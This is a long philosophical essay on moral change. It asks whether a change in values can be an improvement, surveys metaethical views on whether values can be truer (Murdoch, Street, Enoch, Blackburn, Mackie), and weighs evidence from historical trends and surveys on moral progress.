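The young abolitionist who went to live among slaveholders and adopted their views can also say that the change cleared up a confusion. He says he used to judge plantations by what he had read in pamphlets, but has now seen a planter feed and house his workers through a bad year in which Northern factories dismissed theirs. He can even explain why his old friends are still confused, by saying that they have never managed an estate and enjoy feeling righteous.

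This story has the form that Taylor and MacIntyre ask for, so that form can't be enough to show that a change is an improvement. We also have to check whether the story is true. If slaves were well looked after, the young man has to explain why they ran away. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright proposed that a disease, "drapetomania", made them flee. The slaveholder's son, whose views changed in the opposite direction, can simply say that they wanted to be free, which also fits what they said when asked.

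Checking is much harder for some other pairs of converts. A woman who becomes religious may say that pride had kept her from noticing God, while a woman who loses her faith may say that she had believed only because she feared death. Each can explain the other's mistake, and we can't tell which has corrected an error unless we decide whether God exists.

Pete's case is also less certain than the elephant case. We know from experience that a second look is usually more accurate than the first, and the man can check by touching the animal. But Pete's parents were the first to say that he felt cheated, and he later adopted their description. He may have recognised something true about himself, or they may have worn him down. A recruit to a cult also learns to describe his former doubts as confusion, and feels relieved to be rid of them. To find out which happened to Pete, we could ask when he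 used to lose his temper. If it was mostly when his siblings got the same treatment as he did, his parents were probably right.

### When the winners write the history

The winning side also gets to describe the change. The historian William Pettigrew (2014) notes in *How to Place Slavery into British Identity* that recent British prime ministers have regularly invoked abolition. When a Russian official reportedly dismissed Britain as a small island in 2013, David Cameron responded with a list of national achievements that included abolition. If the slaveholders had won, their descendants might have learned at school that abolitionism was a passing fanaticism.

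The slaveholders might well have won. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces the British campaign against slavery to circumstances that the American Revolution created. He has also argued, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that an inevitable movement would have arisen independently in several places, whereas a lasting campaign against slavery started only once. So the abolitionists' victory is poor evidence that they were right. But Anderson's argument doesn't rely on their victory. Slaves were escaping long before anyone knew who would win, and this would still be true if slaveholders had won and left it out of their histories. Luck in how people discovered something also doesn't count against the discovery.

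### A problem for whom?

A slaveholder can agree that slavery has a problem because slaves keep escaping, and propose to solve it with patrols and dogs. Kitcher would object that this solution ignores the slaves, who resent slavery itself. But the slaveholder denies that their resentment matters as much as his convenience. He could add that his moral code already prevents altruism failures very well among slaveholders.

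Musschenga and Meynen observe that a test based on the function of morality seems to need no moral beliefs as a starting point, yet Kitcher derives from it an ideal of deliberation that takes account of every human being's desires. But the fact that rules once helped small bands to cooperate doesn't show whose desires should count now. Jaeggi faces a similar question, since a traditionalist may think that constant questioning stops young people from learning. Bina concludes that any theory of moral progress needs some justified standard of what is better, however imperfect, and proposes people's agency and autonomy as that standard.

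Bina seems right that problem-solving can't replace values altogether. But to persuade a particular slaveholder, we only need to find something that *he* accepts, not a standard that would convince every possible person. Most slaveholders did seem to accept that their slaves' happiness mattered, or they wouldn't have written so much to prove that the slaves were happy. Taylor makes the same point about the Nazis. They didn't defend killing innocent people as such, but claimed that their victims weren't fully human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. We can refute excuses like these without proving that murder is wrong.

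### Changes that are hard to reverse

Some changes are hard to reverse by the same means that produced them. To believe again that the people on his father's estate were contented, the slaveholder's son would have to forget the mother who described the sale of her children, or find evidence that she was lying or that her case was very unusual. The young abolitionist had made no comparable discovery, because everything his old friends had said about slavery was compatible with the planter's generosity in a bad year. But new facts support a change of values only when the old values depended on being wrong about those facts.

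Exposing an inconsistency settles less, because people can resolve it by giving up either of the conflicting views. Condorcet could have made his views consistent by asking women, like slaves, to wait for their rights. That would have been the wrong change, because his case for making slaves wait rested on a prediction about how they would behave, and he had only imagined the evidence for it. When two values conflict and neither depends on a doubtful fact, consistency gives no reason to keep one rather than the other.

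Hearing from people who had no voice before is also hard to undo, except by silencing them again. When white politicians in the American South built up racial segregation after the Civil War, they also took the vote away from most black citizens. A society that listens to more people learns more about what its rules do to people and whether they accept them, though it doesn't have to agree with everyone it hears. This helps animals and small children less, because they can't argue their own case. Others have to speak for them, as white Britons mostly did for slaves, and the case of Condorcet shows how badly a well-meaning spokesman can misjudge the people he speaks for.

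None of this can tell the woman choosing between research and family which is better. If she moves from research to family, she can say she had overlooked how much intimacy matters, and if she later moves back, she can say the same about discovery. Both explanations may be true, and neither requires her to ignore a fact or silence anyone.

These methods also don't work on a slaveholder who knows how much his slaves suffer and doesn't care, because he makes no excuses that we could refute. Taylor thinks that people rarely hold such a view with a clear head, and he concedes that practical reasoning is powerless against anyone who does. If the slaveholder is still making a mistake, it must be about what matters.

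## Can one set of values be truer than another?

A slaveholder who knows all the facts and still doesn't care can be mistaken about what matters only if there is a truth about what matters. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies whether there is such a truth, what moral claims mean, and how anyone could know whether they are true. Some philosophers think values can be true in much the way that claims about the tides can. Others think that calling a value true is only a way of endorsing it, and a few think that no moral claim is true.

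### A mother-in-law looks again

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch invented a test case in the 1960s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* retells it, a woman called M feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, brusque, sometimes rude and "always tiresomely juvenile", though M never lets it show. D then moves away or dies, so M has no chance to treat her differently. But M realises that she is jealous and a snob, and she tries to look afresh at the D she remembers. Gradually she comes to see D as simple instead of vulgar, and spontaneous instead of undignified.

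Murdoch asks us to imagine that M's new view is accurate, though Murdoch accepts that a new view like this could be mistaken. A second mother-in-law might grow lonely and depend on her son for company. Her life would be easier if she liked his wife, and after a while she does. Like M, she now says "spontaneous" where she used to say "undignified". M seems to see her daughter-in-law more clearly than before, but the second woman may only have changed her taste.

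M may not have changed her values. Perhaps she always admired spontaneity but had not noticed that D had it. Stanley Cavell doubted that the case illustrates any general kind of moral learning, as opposed to learning about D. But suppose M also discovers that she had been equating good manners with respect, and comes to care less about ceremony for its own sake. Then her values have changed too, and we can ask whether the new ones are truer.

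Murdoch thought one set of values could be truer than another. In her view, moral reality consists largely of other people, and our fantasies keep us from seeing them. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, notes that she wanted philosophers to ask how we can make ourselves morally better, and that she presented Freud's picture of the mind as a secular version of original sin. If she is right about the mind, a change that hurts someone's vanity deserves more trust than one that flatters it. By this rule, we should trust M's change, which took away a grievance she enjoyed, more than the lonely woman's, which gave her a comfort. The rule is sensible but can mislead. A woman who blames herself for everything might find excuses for a daughter-in-law who really was cruel. To say that she has overcorrected, we need to know what the daughter-in-law was really like and whether cruelty matters.

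### Truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes

Robust realists, such as David Enoch and Derek Parfit, think some things are worth valuing regardless of what anyone thinks of them, even after endless reflection. If D's warmth deserves admiration, it would deserve it even if nobody ever noticed. On this view, one set of values is truer than another if it comes closer to what really matters. The lonely mother-in-law could then have true values by luck, without good grounds for them.

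The evidence for realism is mostly how things seem to people who think carefully and have allowed for their known biases. Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays seems to be making a mistake, and realists take that as some evidence that he is. Enoch adds an indirect argument. Someone deliberating about what to do assumes the question has an answer that she isn't just making up. Enoch thinks that if we can't deliberate without assuming such answers exist, we have reason to believe they do, much as physicists have reason to believe in electrons because they need them to explain what they observe.

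Electrons leave tracks in a detector, but robust realists usually say that truths about value don't cause anything. M can't compare her opinion of D with D's real worth. It is then hard to explain how anyone's values came to match such truths.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006) turns this puzzle into an argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants. People almost everywhere think they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours.

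Selection influenced our values indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies that we share with other animals, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. People can reflect on these tendencies and reject some of them. But Street thinks that if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered values would have been very different too.

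A realist has to explain how evolution's influence on our values is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, we could have reached the truth only by luck. For example, suppose selection settled our answers to twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions about value. If each answer had an even chance of being right, the chance that all twenty were right would be about one in a million.

Street argues that reflection can't be relied on to correct the errors, because people can test a value only against their other values and the facts. If most of their values were mistaken to begin with, they have been sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

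Suppose instead that there is a relation. The obvious one is that our ancestors survived because they could detect truths about value, which Street calls the tracking account. She thinks it fails as science. Parents who valued their children looked after them and so left more descendants, and this explanation doesn't require that they were right to value them. Noticing predators helped our ancestors avoid being eaten, but it isn't clear how noticing an independent truth about value would have helped them. The tracking account also can't explain why people are so inclined to treat outsiders worse, if that inclination is a mistake. M's snobbery may be a mild case of this inclination.

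Street concludes that value depends on valuers. Natural selection made us dislike breaking our bones, and on this view breaking them is bad because that dislike holds up when we examine it in light of our other values. If so, it is no coincidence that our judgments about what is bad are so often right.

Realists have challenged both parts of the argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed. Another reply is that moral knowledge may be a by-product of other abilities, just as people can do astrophysics even though it didn't help their ancestors survive. Street answers that an ability to grasp independent truths about value would, like an eye, be too specialised to arise by accident. That seems too strong if much of ethics needs only general reasoning, such as noticing that two cases are alike.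 But general reasoning has to start from some values, and her argument is about those starting values.

Realists also often appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who has taken a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. It would be odd to insist that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. If we say that it is no longer pain because he doesn't dislike it, we admit that the badness of pain depends on an attitude. But Parfit and Thomas Nagel could accept this and still say that pain is bad because of how it feels to the sufferer, which doesn't depend on anyone's *opinion* about whether it matters.

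### A third factor

Enoch has a different reply. He accepts that truths about value neither caused our values nor resulted from them, and looks for a third factor that explains why the two match. Two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other, because the same person set them both. In simplified form, his argument runs:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection tended to make our ancestors value what helped them survive.
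3. So selection tended to make them value things that were at least somewhat good.

Reflection can then correct and extend these values, because some of them were roughly accurate to begin with. If the twenty questions all concern things that help people survive, the realist needs only survival to be good, instead of needing twenty lucky matches. By the same crude counting, the chance of that is one in two. She might add that it makes no sense to talk about chances here, because if survival is good, it could hardly have failed to be.

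The obvious objection is that Enoch's argument begs the question. Evolution would have made us believe the first premise whether or not it was true, so we can't use that premise to show that evolution gave us true beliefs. Lions who could reason and thought it good to kill other males' cubs could argue that killing them is good, that selection made lions value it, and that selection therefore led lions to the truth. Their argument has the same form as Enoch's, so the form alone can't show whose values are right.

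Realists reply that nobody can defend a basic source of belief without relying on it. For example, people explain why eyesight is reliable by citing facts about light and the eye that they discovered by looking. If this is acceptable for eyesight, it is hard to see why it should be forbidden for values. But scientists using their eyes have discovered optical illusions and colour blindness, and they could have found that eyesight was less reliable than it turned out to be. Enoch's argument is much less likely to reveal errors in our values, because it starts by assuming that what selection favoured is good.

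Whether the argument begs the question seems to depend on what the realist is trying to show. If Street is claiming that realists' own beliefs don't fit together, realists are entitled to use all those beliefs in reply, including the belief that survival is good. Enoch shows how the beliefs could fit together, but this would not convince someone who doubts the values evolution gave us. A realist can also argue that if survival is good, selection pushed our values in roughly the right direction, and if it isn't, we should be sceptical about our values anyway. Evolution then adds little to the older question of how anyone knows that survival is good, but robust realists still have to answer that question.

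Some realists don't need such a reply. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's version of realism does without a tracking relation, but the paper argues that his view faces another version of the dilemma.

M can doubt her first impression of D without settling any of this. Jealousy would have made D seem vulgar to her whatever D was like, so realists and their opponents can agree that the impression is poor evidence. Loneliness casts the same doubt on the second woman's fondness. But discovering a bias only takes away support for a view. It doesn't show that the view is wrong.

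### Values as natural facts

Naturalist realists, such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, think that facts about value are natural facts, much as water is H₂O. If so, these facts can have effects, and we can investigate them. Suppose part of being good company is putting people at ease. M could ask whether D's guests relaxed and came back. Her new view would be truer if it explained the guests' behavior better than her old one.

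It is hard to say which natural facts are the valuable ones. M's friends may think a good daughter-in-law is dignified and discreet, while D's friends think she is warm and frank. Both groups may be right about which women have which qualities and still disagree about which qualities matter. Sturgeon and Brink would look for the answer in the moral theory that best fits everything else we believe. But that means relying on the values we already have, so Street thinks the dilemma returns.

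A naturalist could say instead that "good" refers to whatever the speaker's group actually values. Then the two groups would mean different things by "good", and neither would be mistaken. Street doesn't count such views as realist. She also excludes Railton's account of a person's good, because a change in the person's attitudes could change what is good for that person.

### Learning to respond to what is there

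David Wiggins and John McDowell think that values are real but that we can't understand them apart from human responses. McDowell compares them to colours. A letterbox is red even when nobody is looking at it, but we can't understand what redness is without knowing how red things look to people. Values differ from colours in that an admirable thing *merits* admiration, whereas a red thing merely causes people to see red. So people can laugh at a joke that isn't funny, or fail to admire someone who deserves it.

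According to sensibility theory, one set of values is truer than another if its responses are more fitting. McDowell describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Kieran Setiya objects that what we perceive morally need not be a requirement to *do* anything. M's case supports this objection, because D has gone and M has nothing left to do.

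The theory fits M's case well in other ways. Words like "spontaneous" and "rude" describe and evaluate at once, and Hilary Putnam, who took up Murdoch's ideas, argued that we can't separate the two parts. M can also use the kind of evidence people ordinarily use. She can recall particular afternoons and point out what she missed, and a friend who was there can disagree. Wiggins thinks that in some cases the reasons leave a person with nothing else to think, for example that slavery is wrong, and that this can explain why people come to agree.

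However, M's old friends may say that she has lost her standards and that they can still see how vulgar D was. The natural answer is to trust the better judge, the person who responds to things as they merit, but this is circular because M and her friends disagree about what D merits. Sensibility theorists accept the circle and point out that we can still give detailed reasons within it, as critics do when they argue about a film, but a cult recruit can do that too.

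### What a person's own values commit her to

Constructivists think that truths about value come from the point of view of someone who has to decide what to do. Christine Korsgaard argues that some of these truths apply to anyone who acts at all. A person who acts for reasons follows a desire only if she decides it is worth following, and so treats her own capacity to choose as a source of value. Korsgaard thinks this person must then value everyone's capacity to choose, since there is nothing special about her own.

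On this account, M's old values were mistaken if she valued D only as an accessory to her son. Her new view is truer because she now takes D seriously as someone with a life of her own. It is less clear that M could use the account to decide whether D's chatter was delightful or tiresome. Critics also doubt the last step, because a father can put his own child first without having to put every other child first too, and someone might likewise value her own capacity to choose without having to value D's.

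Street, a different kind of constructivist, thinks that what is true for a person depends on the values that person happens to start with. In her sketch, someone who thinks that belonging to another group is a reason to treat people worse is mistaken if that judgement wouldn't survive his own reflective equilibrium. M cares about being fair, so her contempt for D was probably a mistake by her own values. The lonely woman's fondness might survive too, once she noticed where it came from, and then it would be as true for her as M's is for M.

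A perfectly consistent snob would not be mistaken, and neither would the slaveholder who knows everything and doesn't care. If brainwashers changed all of M's values at once, different things would become true for her, and there would be no further truth about whether to judge the change by her old values or her new ones.

Relativists hold that moral truth depends on the outlook of a group or culture. "D is undignified" may then be true by the standards of M's generation and false by her grandchildren's. M can be wrong about what her own group's standards imply, but if she exchanges them for another group's, neither set is truer than the other. The simplest version of relativism implies that the first abolitionists were wrong by definition, because most people around them disagreed. A subtler relativist can say that a society's deeper standards sometimes condemn what most of its members do,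 but this doesn't help if those deeper standards are also cruel.

### Can I be the one who is fundamentally wrong?

Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe anything. When M says that D deserves admiration, she is admiring D, or something close to it. This seems to leave no room for truth or error, but Simon Blackburn tries to make room for them with his theory of quasi-realism. In his view, saying it is true that D deserves admiration adds nothing to saying that she deserves it. If M says that D would have deserved admiration even if nobody had noticed, she is taking a moral stand against making D's worth depend on other people's notice. *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism* (Kramer 2017) defends the view that moral realism itself is best understood as a moral doctrine.

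Blackburn also explains self-doubt. When M wonders whether she is wrong about D, she is worried that some improvement, such as more information or a better imagination, would change her mind. This lets him distinguish the two mothers-in-law, because the lonely woman's fondness might fade if she understood her motives, while M's admiration would remain.

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan finds a problem with this account. A belief is stable if the believer would keep it through any change she regards as an improvement. A fundamental moral error is a stable belief that is wrong. Suppose M's friend Augusta has a stable belief that well-born people matter more than others. M can easily think that Augusta is fundamentally mistaken. Augusta would keep her belief through every change she considers an improvement, but she would give it up after changes that M considers improvements,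 such as gaining more sympathy for people unlike herself.

M can't say the same about herself. If one of her beliefs is stable, nothing she would regard as an improvement would make her give it up. And on Blackburn's account, being mistaken means holding a belief that an improvement would make her give up. So M can conclude, without examining any of her values, that she is not fundamentally mistaken, although other people may be. Augusta can conclude the same about herself.

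This guarantee is less comforting than it sounds, because M doesn't know which of her beliefs are stable, and a good conversation might change any of them. Still, if Augusta can be wrong in a way that no amount of reflection would reveal to her, it is strange that M can rule out this kind of error in her own case.

Blackburn can reply that he was describing what people do when they doubt themselves, not defining moral error. On this reply, "whatever I would still believe after improvement is true" is a moral claim, and an arrogant one, which a quasi-realist can reject. Ridge (2015) argues in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that Egan confuses what *could* happen with what *would* happen. On Ridge's theory of self-doubt, M can consistently judge that one of her beliefs is stable and that it might be mistaken.

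*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) approaches the problem through the vice of smugness and the corresponding virtue of humility. M can be humble in practice by listening to Augusta, remembering that she has been wrong about people before, and looking again. An expressivist could also accept Egan's conclusion and say that nobody can make sense of the thought that she herself is fundamentally mistaken.

Anyone who takes that last option has to give up a belief many people seem to hold, that even their best reflection might leave them with a false value. Realists can easily keep this belief, though they have to add that a person with such a value might never find out that it is false. In their replies, Blackburn and Ridge try to keep the belief without realism. If they succeed, it will be harder to tell what a quasi-realist and a realist still disagree about when either calls M's new values truer.

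### Perhaps no values are true

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral claims are meant to describe requirements that bind people regardless of what they want. He thought there were no such requirements, so he concluded that all these claims are false. This view, called error theory, doesn't affect the ordinary facts about D. She may have meant no disrespect when she used M's first name, and M's beliefs about that can become truer. But "D deserves better" and "D should know her place" would both be false if meant as moral claims.

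Ronald Dworkin objected that nobody can reject all of morality from a neutral position outside it. Someone who says that nothing is wrong implies that torture isn't wrong, which sounds like a moral claim in need of a moral defence. Kramer defends this objection. An error theorist can answer that denying all moral claims isn't making one, just as denying that witches exist isn't practising witchcraft. Even if that answer works, Mackie's argument has to be more convincing than the belief that torture is wrong, and many people find few philosophical arguments that convincing.

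### Does progress require moral facts?

Some realists argue that if values have improved, they must have come closer to the moral facts. Sauer believes in moral progress but rejects this argument in *Moral Teleology*. He distinguishes two claims. The stronger is that moral facts helped to *cause* the improvements, as Michael Huemer argues about the spread of liberal values. The weaker, which Sauer concentrates on, is that we need moral facts to make sense of calling them improvements.

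People who undergo a moral conversion often feel that something outside them forced the new view on them, and a realist may say that the truth did so. But the outside cause can be something else, such as a film. Sauer quotes Bruce Waller, who traced his concern about animal suffering to seeing *Bambi* at an impressionable age and thought he might have happily eaten meat if he had seen *Rambo* instead. People who convert to worse values can also feel that their new view was forced on them, and no moral fact explains those cases.

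Sauer also points out that things can get better without getting truer, as wheels have since prehistory. Kitcher thinks moral rules improve in a similar way, by helping people cooperate better. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that this can't account for growing concern for animals or severely disabled people, who may have little to offer in return. Sauer suggests that people will campaign on behalf of their disabled relatives. This may explain why the concern spread, but it doesn't show that the change was an improvement.

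Sauer's main argument is that people have always agreed about the basics. Realists often say that people started out with very different values and are gradually converging, and that the best explanation is that they are discovering the same truths. Sauer replies that if there was no deep disagreement at the start, there is no convergence to explain. He cites a study by Oliver Curry and colleagues of historical and anthropological records from 60 societies. It looked at seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives and dividing things fairly, and found that people considered them morally good in 99.9% of cases.

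Sauer adds that if there were moral facts to discover, we should expect *more* disagreement. Most people don't know or believe what physicists have found out about the universe, because so much of it is surprising. But he thinks moral philosophers have discovered hardly anything that other people didn't already know.

Realists can answer that some facts are easy to discover. Nearly everyone agrees that trees exist, and this agreement isn't evidence that they don't. It may be equally easy to know that pain is bad. The agreement Sauer describes is also very general. A society of slaveholders can value fairness and helping the group as much as anyone, and still disagree violently with abolitionists about who is owed fairness. Sauer would trace much of this disagreement to false beliefs about slaves, but a slaveholder who had no false beliefs and didn't care about slaves would still disagree.

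The realist's best answer may be to ask Sauer what makes a change an improvement. Sauer describes progress partly in terms of "legitimate human interests", but the realist can ask why a slaveholder's interests are less legitimate than his slaves'. If Sauer can say only that we now disapprove of slavery, he seems to be judging past values by how closely they match ours. Other replies are open to antirealists, however. A constructivist can say that most slaveholders' own values condemned slavery, and a quasi-realist can say that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

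Sauer therefore seems right that someone can believe in moral progress without being a robust realist. That person still needs some standard by which the later values are better, and a thoroughgoing relativist or error theorist will struggle to provide one. If they also want to say that the slaveholder is mistaken, even though he could never discover this from his own outlook, then realism gives the most straightforward account of what they mean, but they would still have to explain how they know he is mistaken.

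| View | What "truer" values would be | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Robust realism | Closer to what matters whatever anyone thinks | Explaining how anyone could know |
| Naturalist realism | Closer to the natural facts that make things good | Showing which natural facts those are |
| Sensibility theory | More fitting responses to people and things | Deciding who judges well |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | Closer to what anyone who acts must value | Getting from one's own worth to other people's |
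| Street's constructivism | More likely to survive one's own reflection | A consistent snob makes no mistake |
| Relativism | Closer to the standards of one's group | No group's standards are truer than another's |
| Expressivism | Values the speaker endorses as better | Doubting one's own deepest values |
| Error theory | None are true | "Slavery is wrong" is false |

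## Have historical changes in moral opinion been improvements?

If some values are truer than others, people may have been getting closer to them over the centuries. Martin Luther King Jr., paraphrasing the abolitionist Theodore Parker, said that "the arc of the moral universe is long, but it bends towards justice". *Lay theories of moral progress* contrasts this hope with the view that moral progress happens only if people work for it. A sceptic would doubt that there has been any progress, since people tend to approve of whatever history produced their own opinions.

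### A test for moral progress

Past opinions can look like steps towards present ones even if they changed at random. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a way to find out whether the changes were random. He imagines that a culture's values vary on 26 scales, labelled A to Z, each running from −1 to +1. One scale might be racial equality. A society at +0.8 treats it as a great good, while a society at −0.3 thinks people ought to favour their own race.

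If values change at random, no position should be hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and differ in direction between cultures. If values instead tend towards the truth, and the truth about racial equality is +0.8, then societies near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and a society at −0.6 should move towards it, perhaps with setbacks. So a researcher would look for positions that societies tend to move towards and stay near, and for trends that many societies share.

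The test would need a record of moral opinion in many cultures over centuries, or preferably millennia. Even then, opinion could appear to be drawn toward a position when it isn't. Suppose a society's opinion stays at 0, but errors in the surviving documents make it appear to be at +0.3 or −0.3 at random. After a reading of +0.3, the next will be the same or lower, and after −0.3, the same or higher, so opinion will seem to be drawn toward 0.

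A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post points out that a trend could also arise by chance, because random changes can have momentum. If opinion had a 99% chance of keeping its direction each year, about 13% of societies would move the same way for 200 years straight. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks it may be better to compare cultures than to follow one, since momentum alone would carry different cultures in different directions. But this works only if the cultures are independent, because a country that copies another will share its random trend.

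### What surveys show

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981. *World Value Drift*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, discusses an analysis of 40 of these questions in the 76 countries that took part more than once. Overall, the countries' values moved further apart, most of all on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce and abortion can be justified, and on whether children should learn obedience. The spread between countries on homosexuality more than doubled.

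Moral opinion in two countries can diverge because it changes in opposite directions, or in the same direction at different speeds. The table gives an example pair of countries for each case. The scale for homosexuality runs from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| | Earlier survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children, Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Obedience is important in children, Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
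| Homosexuality is justifiable, Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable, Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half because Canada changed faster. Someone who believes that moral opinion develops along the same path everywhere can say that Hong Kong is moving more slowly, but can't say that about Pakistan, at least on obedience.

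On average, European and American countries moved towards tolerance and individual freedom on the questions where countries diverged most, while Asian and African countries stayed about where they were. Neighbouring countries also became more alike. The overall pattern seems to lie somewhere between worldwide convergence on one set of values and 76 independent random walks. Four decades is a short time in which to test for convergence, though, and the divergence has slowed.

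Some of the best evidence that opinion returns after straying concerns attitudes people may not report in a survey. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022) analysed results from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. Some of these attitudes moved towards neutrality over the long term. Political and social events could interrupt this movement, but the attitudes eventually returned to their earlier trend. This matches the pattern Schwitzgebel's arc predicts, though over years rather than centuries.

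### Huemer's argument from convergence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer argues that societies around the world have been converging on liberal values, and that moral truth explains this trend. By liberal values he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. People called Alexander "the Great" for conquests that would now make him a criminal. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Every country has outlawed slavery.

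Huemer gives several reasons for thinking that moral opinion has not changed at random. The trend has lasted for centuries and reached nearly every society, and the changes on different issues are consistent with one another. He lists nine issues, including war, torture, slavery and women's suffrage, on which opinion has become more liberal. If opinion on each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine becoming more liberal would be one in 512.

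That calculation assumes that the issues are independent and Huemer would have listed them whichever way opinion had moved. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, thinks the trend partly reflects selection bias and a Western perspective on history, though he accepts that something needs explaining. He also argues that the changes influenced one another. Someone who comes to believe in equality by opposing slavery may notice that the same argument applies to women. If one change led to the other eight, the coincidence is much smaller, but we would still need to know why that one change spread so widely.

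Huemer thinks moral opinion changes because of reformers, not because moral facts act on people directly. On his account, some people in every society are slightly less biased than their neighbours and can see a few of its moral errors, though they rarely see far beyond their own time. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Huemer expects such reformers to be persuasive, because they tend to reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. Once they have moved opinion a little, the next generation of reformers can start from there. If this process makes moral beliefs more accurate, and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would eventually abolish it.

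The weak point in Huemer's argument is the assumption that influential reformers tend to be right. In the early twentieth century, many prominent scientists and writers campaigned for eugenics, which they considered enlightened. Huemer can call eugenics a temporary mistake, since he claims only a long-run tendency. But in calling it a mistake, he relies on the liberal values that his argument was meant to support.

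Hanson raises a different problem in *Testing Moral Progress*. Someone who learns rationally can't predict which way her opinion will move. If she is 60% sure that a practice is wrong and expects to be 70% sure next year, she should already be 70% sure. So her estimates should follow a random walk, but Huemer describes a steady trend. This almost reverses Schwitzgebel's test, because opinions that move unpredictably could be a sign of good learning.

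Hanson's point allows for a trend that only an outsider could predict. If most of the balls in an urn are red, someone who draws them one at a time will usually become more and more confident of this, although she can't know in advance that she will. Huemer's reformers and their neighbours also aren't ideal learners, since they give up their biases slowly. Still, after opinion had become more liberal on several issues, good reasoners should have expected the trend to continue and changed their minds sooner, so if this was a kind of learning, it was slow and inefficient.

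### Wealth and power

Hanson also thinks that if people were learning moral truths, they would mostly learn them from each other. Learning might then explain why the world's average opinion changes, but not why countries differ so much at any one time. He points out that one of the two main ways national values differ is closely related to wealth. A realist could answer that wealth gives people education and time to think, but wealth can't be the whole explanation. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about the same starting point, and their attitudes to homosexuality moved further apart.

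*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) explains the trend mainly by self-interest. Nomadic foragers, who were once the whole human population, don't let one adult man give orders to another. According to Cofnas, their ancestors established such rules because most people dislike being bullied. Farming then made large, hierarchical societies possible, and their armies wiped out or absorbed the foragers. Ordinary people have been trying to win back decent treatment ever since, and they tend to succeed when they gain political power. If this is right, equality fell and then rose again, rather than rising steadily through history, at least among men within the same group.

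Groups that win rights for themselves often leave others out, and the others then demand the same rights. In 1780 a slave called Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the American revolutionaries failed to apply equality to slaves if they had discovered a moral truth about it. He thinks a simpler explanation is that each group wanted better treatment for itself.

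Self-interest explains Bett's decision to go to court better than it explains her victory, since the court had little to gain from freeing her. Cofnas suggests that the state already had a strong abolitionist movement, and he uses empathy to explain why people help those who can't force them to. He thinks societies became more sensitive to cruelty as governments got better at preventing violence, because people who rarely see violence find it more shocking. He also warns against treating every fall in violence as a change of values. For example, the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but nobody thinks it fell because Americans used to approve of murder and then changed their minds.

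Cofnas concludes that antirealists can explain the spread of liberalism as well as realists can, which leaves open whether realism is true. He argues that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors look after relatives and people who might return a favour, so we have no reason to think it detects moral truths. This applies the Darwinian dilemma to a single emotion. But empathy can help people judge more accurately how others feel. A slaveholder who comes to sympathise with his slaves may discover that they are miserable, whatever the evolutionary origin of his sympathy.

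Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, objects that Cofnas assumes without argument that self-interest doesn't lead people towards moral truth. On some moral theories, the right rules are the ones that self-interested people would rationally agree to live under. If such a theory is correct, people who insist on better treatment may be moving their society towards moral truth without trying to. Whether the trend is evidence of improvement therefore depends on which moral theory is correct, and we can't determine that from the trend itself.

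### When moral concern grows and shrinks

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain why people sometimes extend moral concern to outsiders and sometimes withdraw it. They reject the view that evolution has made people too tribal for an inclusive morality to last. As Cofnas summarises their theory, outsiders could bring our ancestors disease, compete with them for food or attack them, but could also be partners for trade or marriage. Human psychology adapted to both possibilities, so people become more exclusive when they see signs of danger and can become more inclusive when they feel safe.

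On this theory, moral concern should grow as societies become safer and richer, and shrink when conditions become harsh or people think they have. A politician who convinces a prosperous public that immigrants spread disease could produce the same reaction as a real epidemic. So Schwitzgebel would find that a society that has reached inclusive values keeps them easily while times are good but easily loses them when conditions worsen.

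Cofnas objects that the theory doesn't explain how women gained rights. He argues that men oppressed women because they had more power and could ignore what women wanted, not because they saw women as a dangerous group of outsiders. The two explanations seem to work best together, since a group that is gaining power will find it easier to win rights from people who aren't afraid of it.

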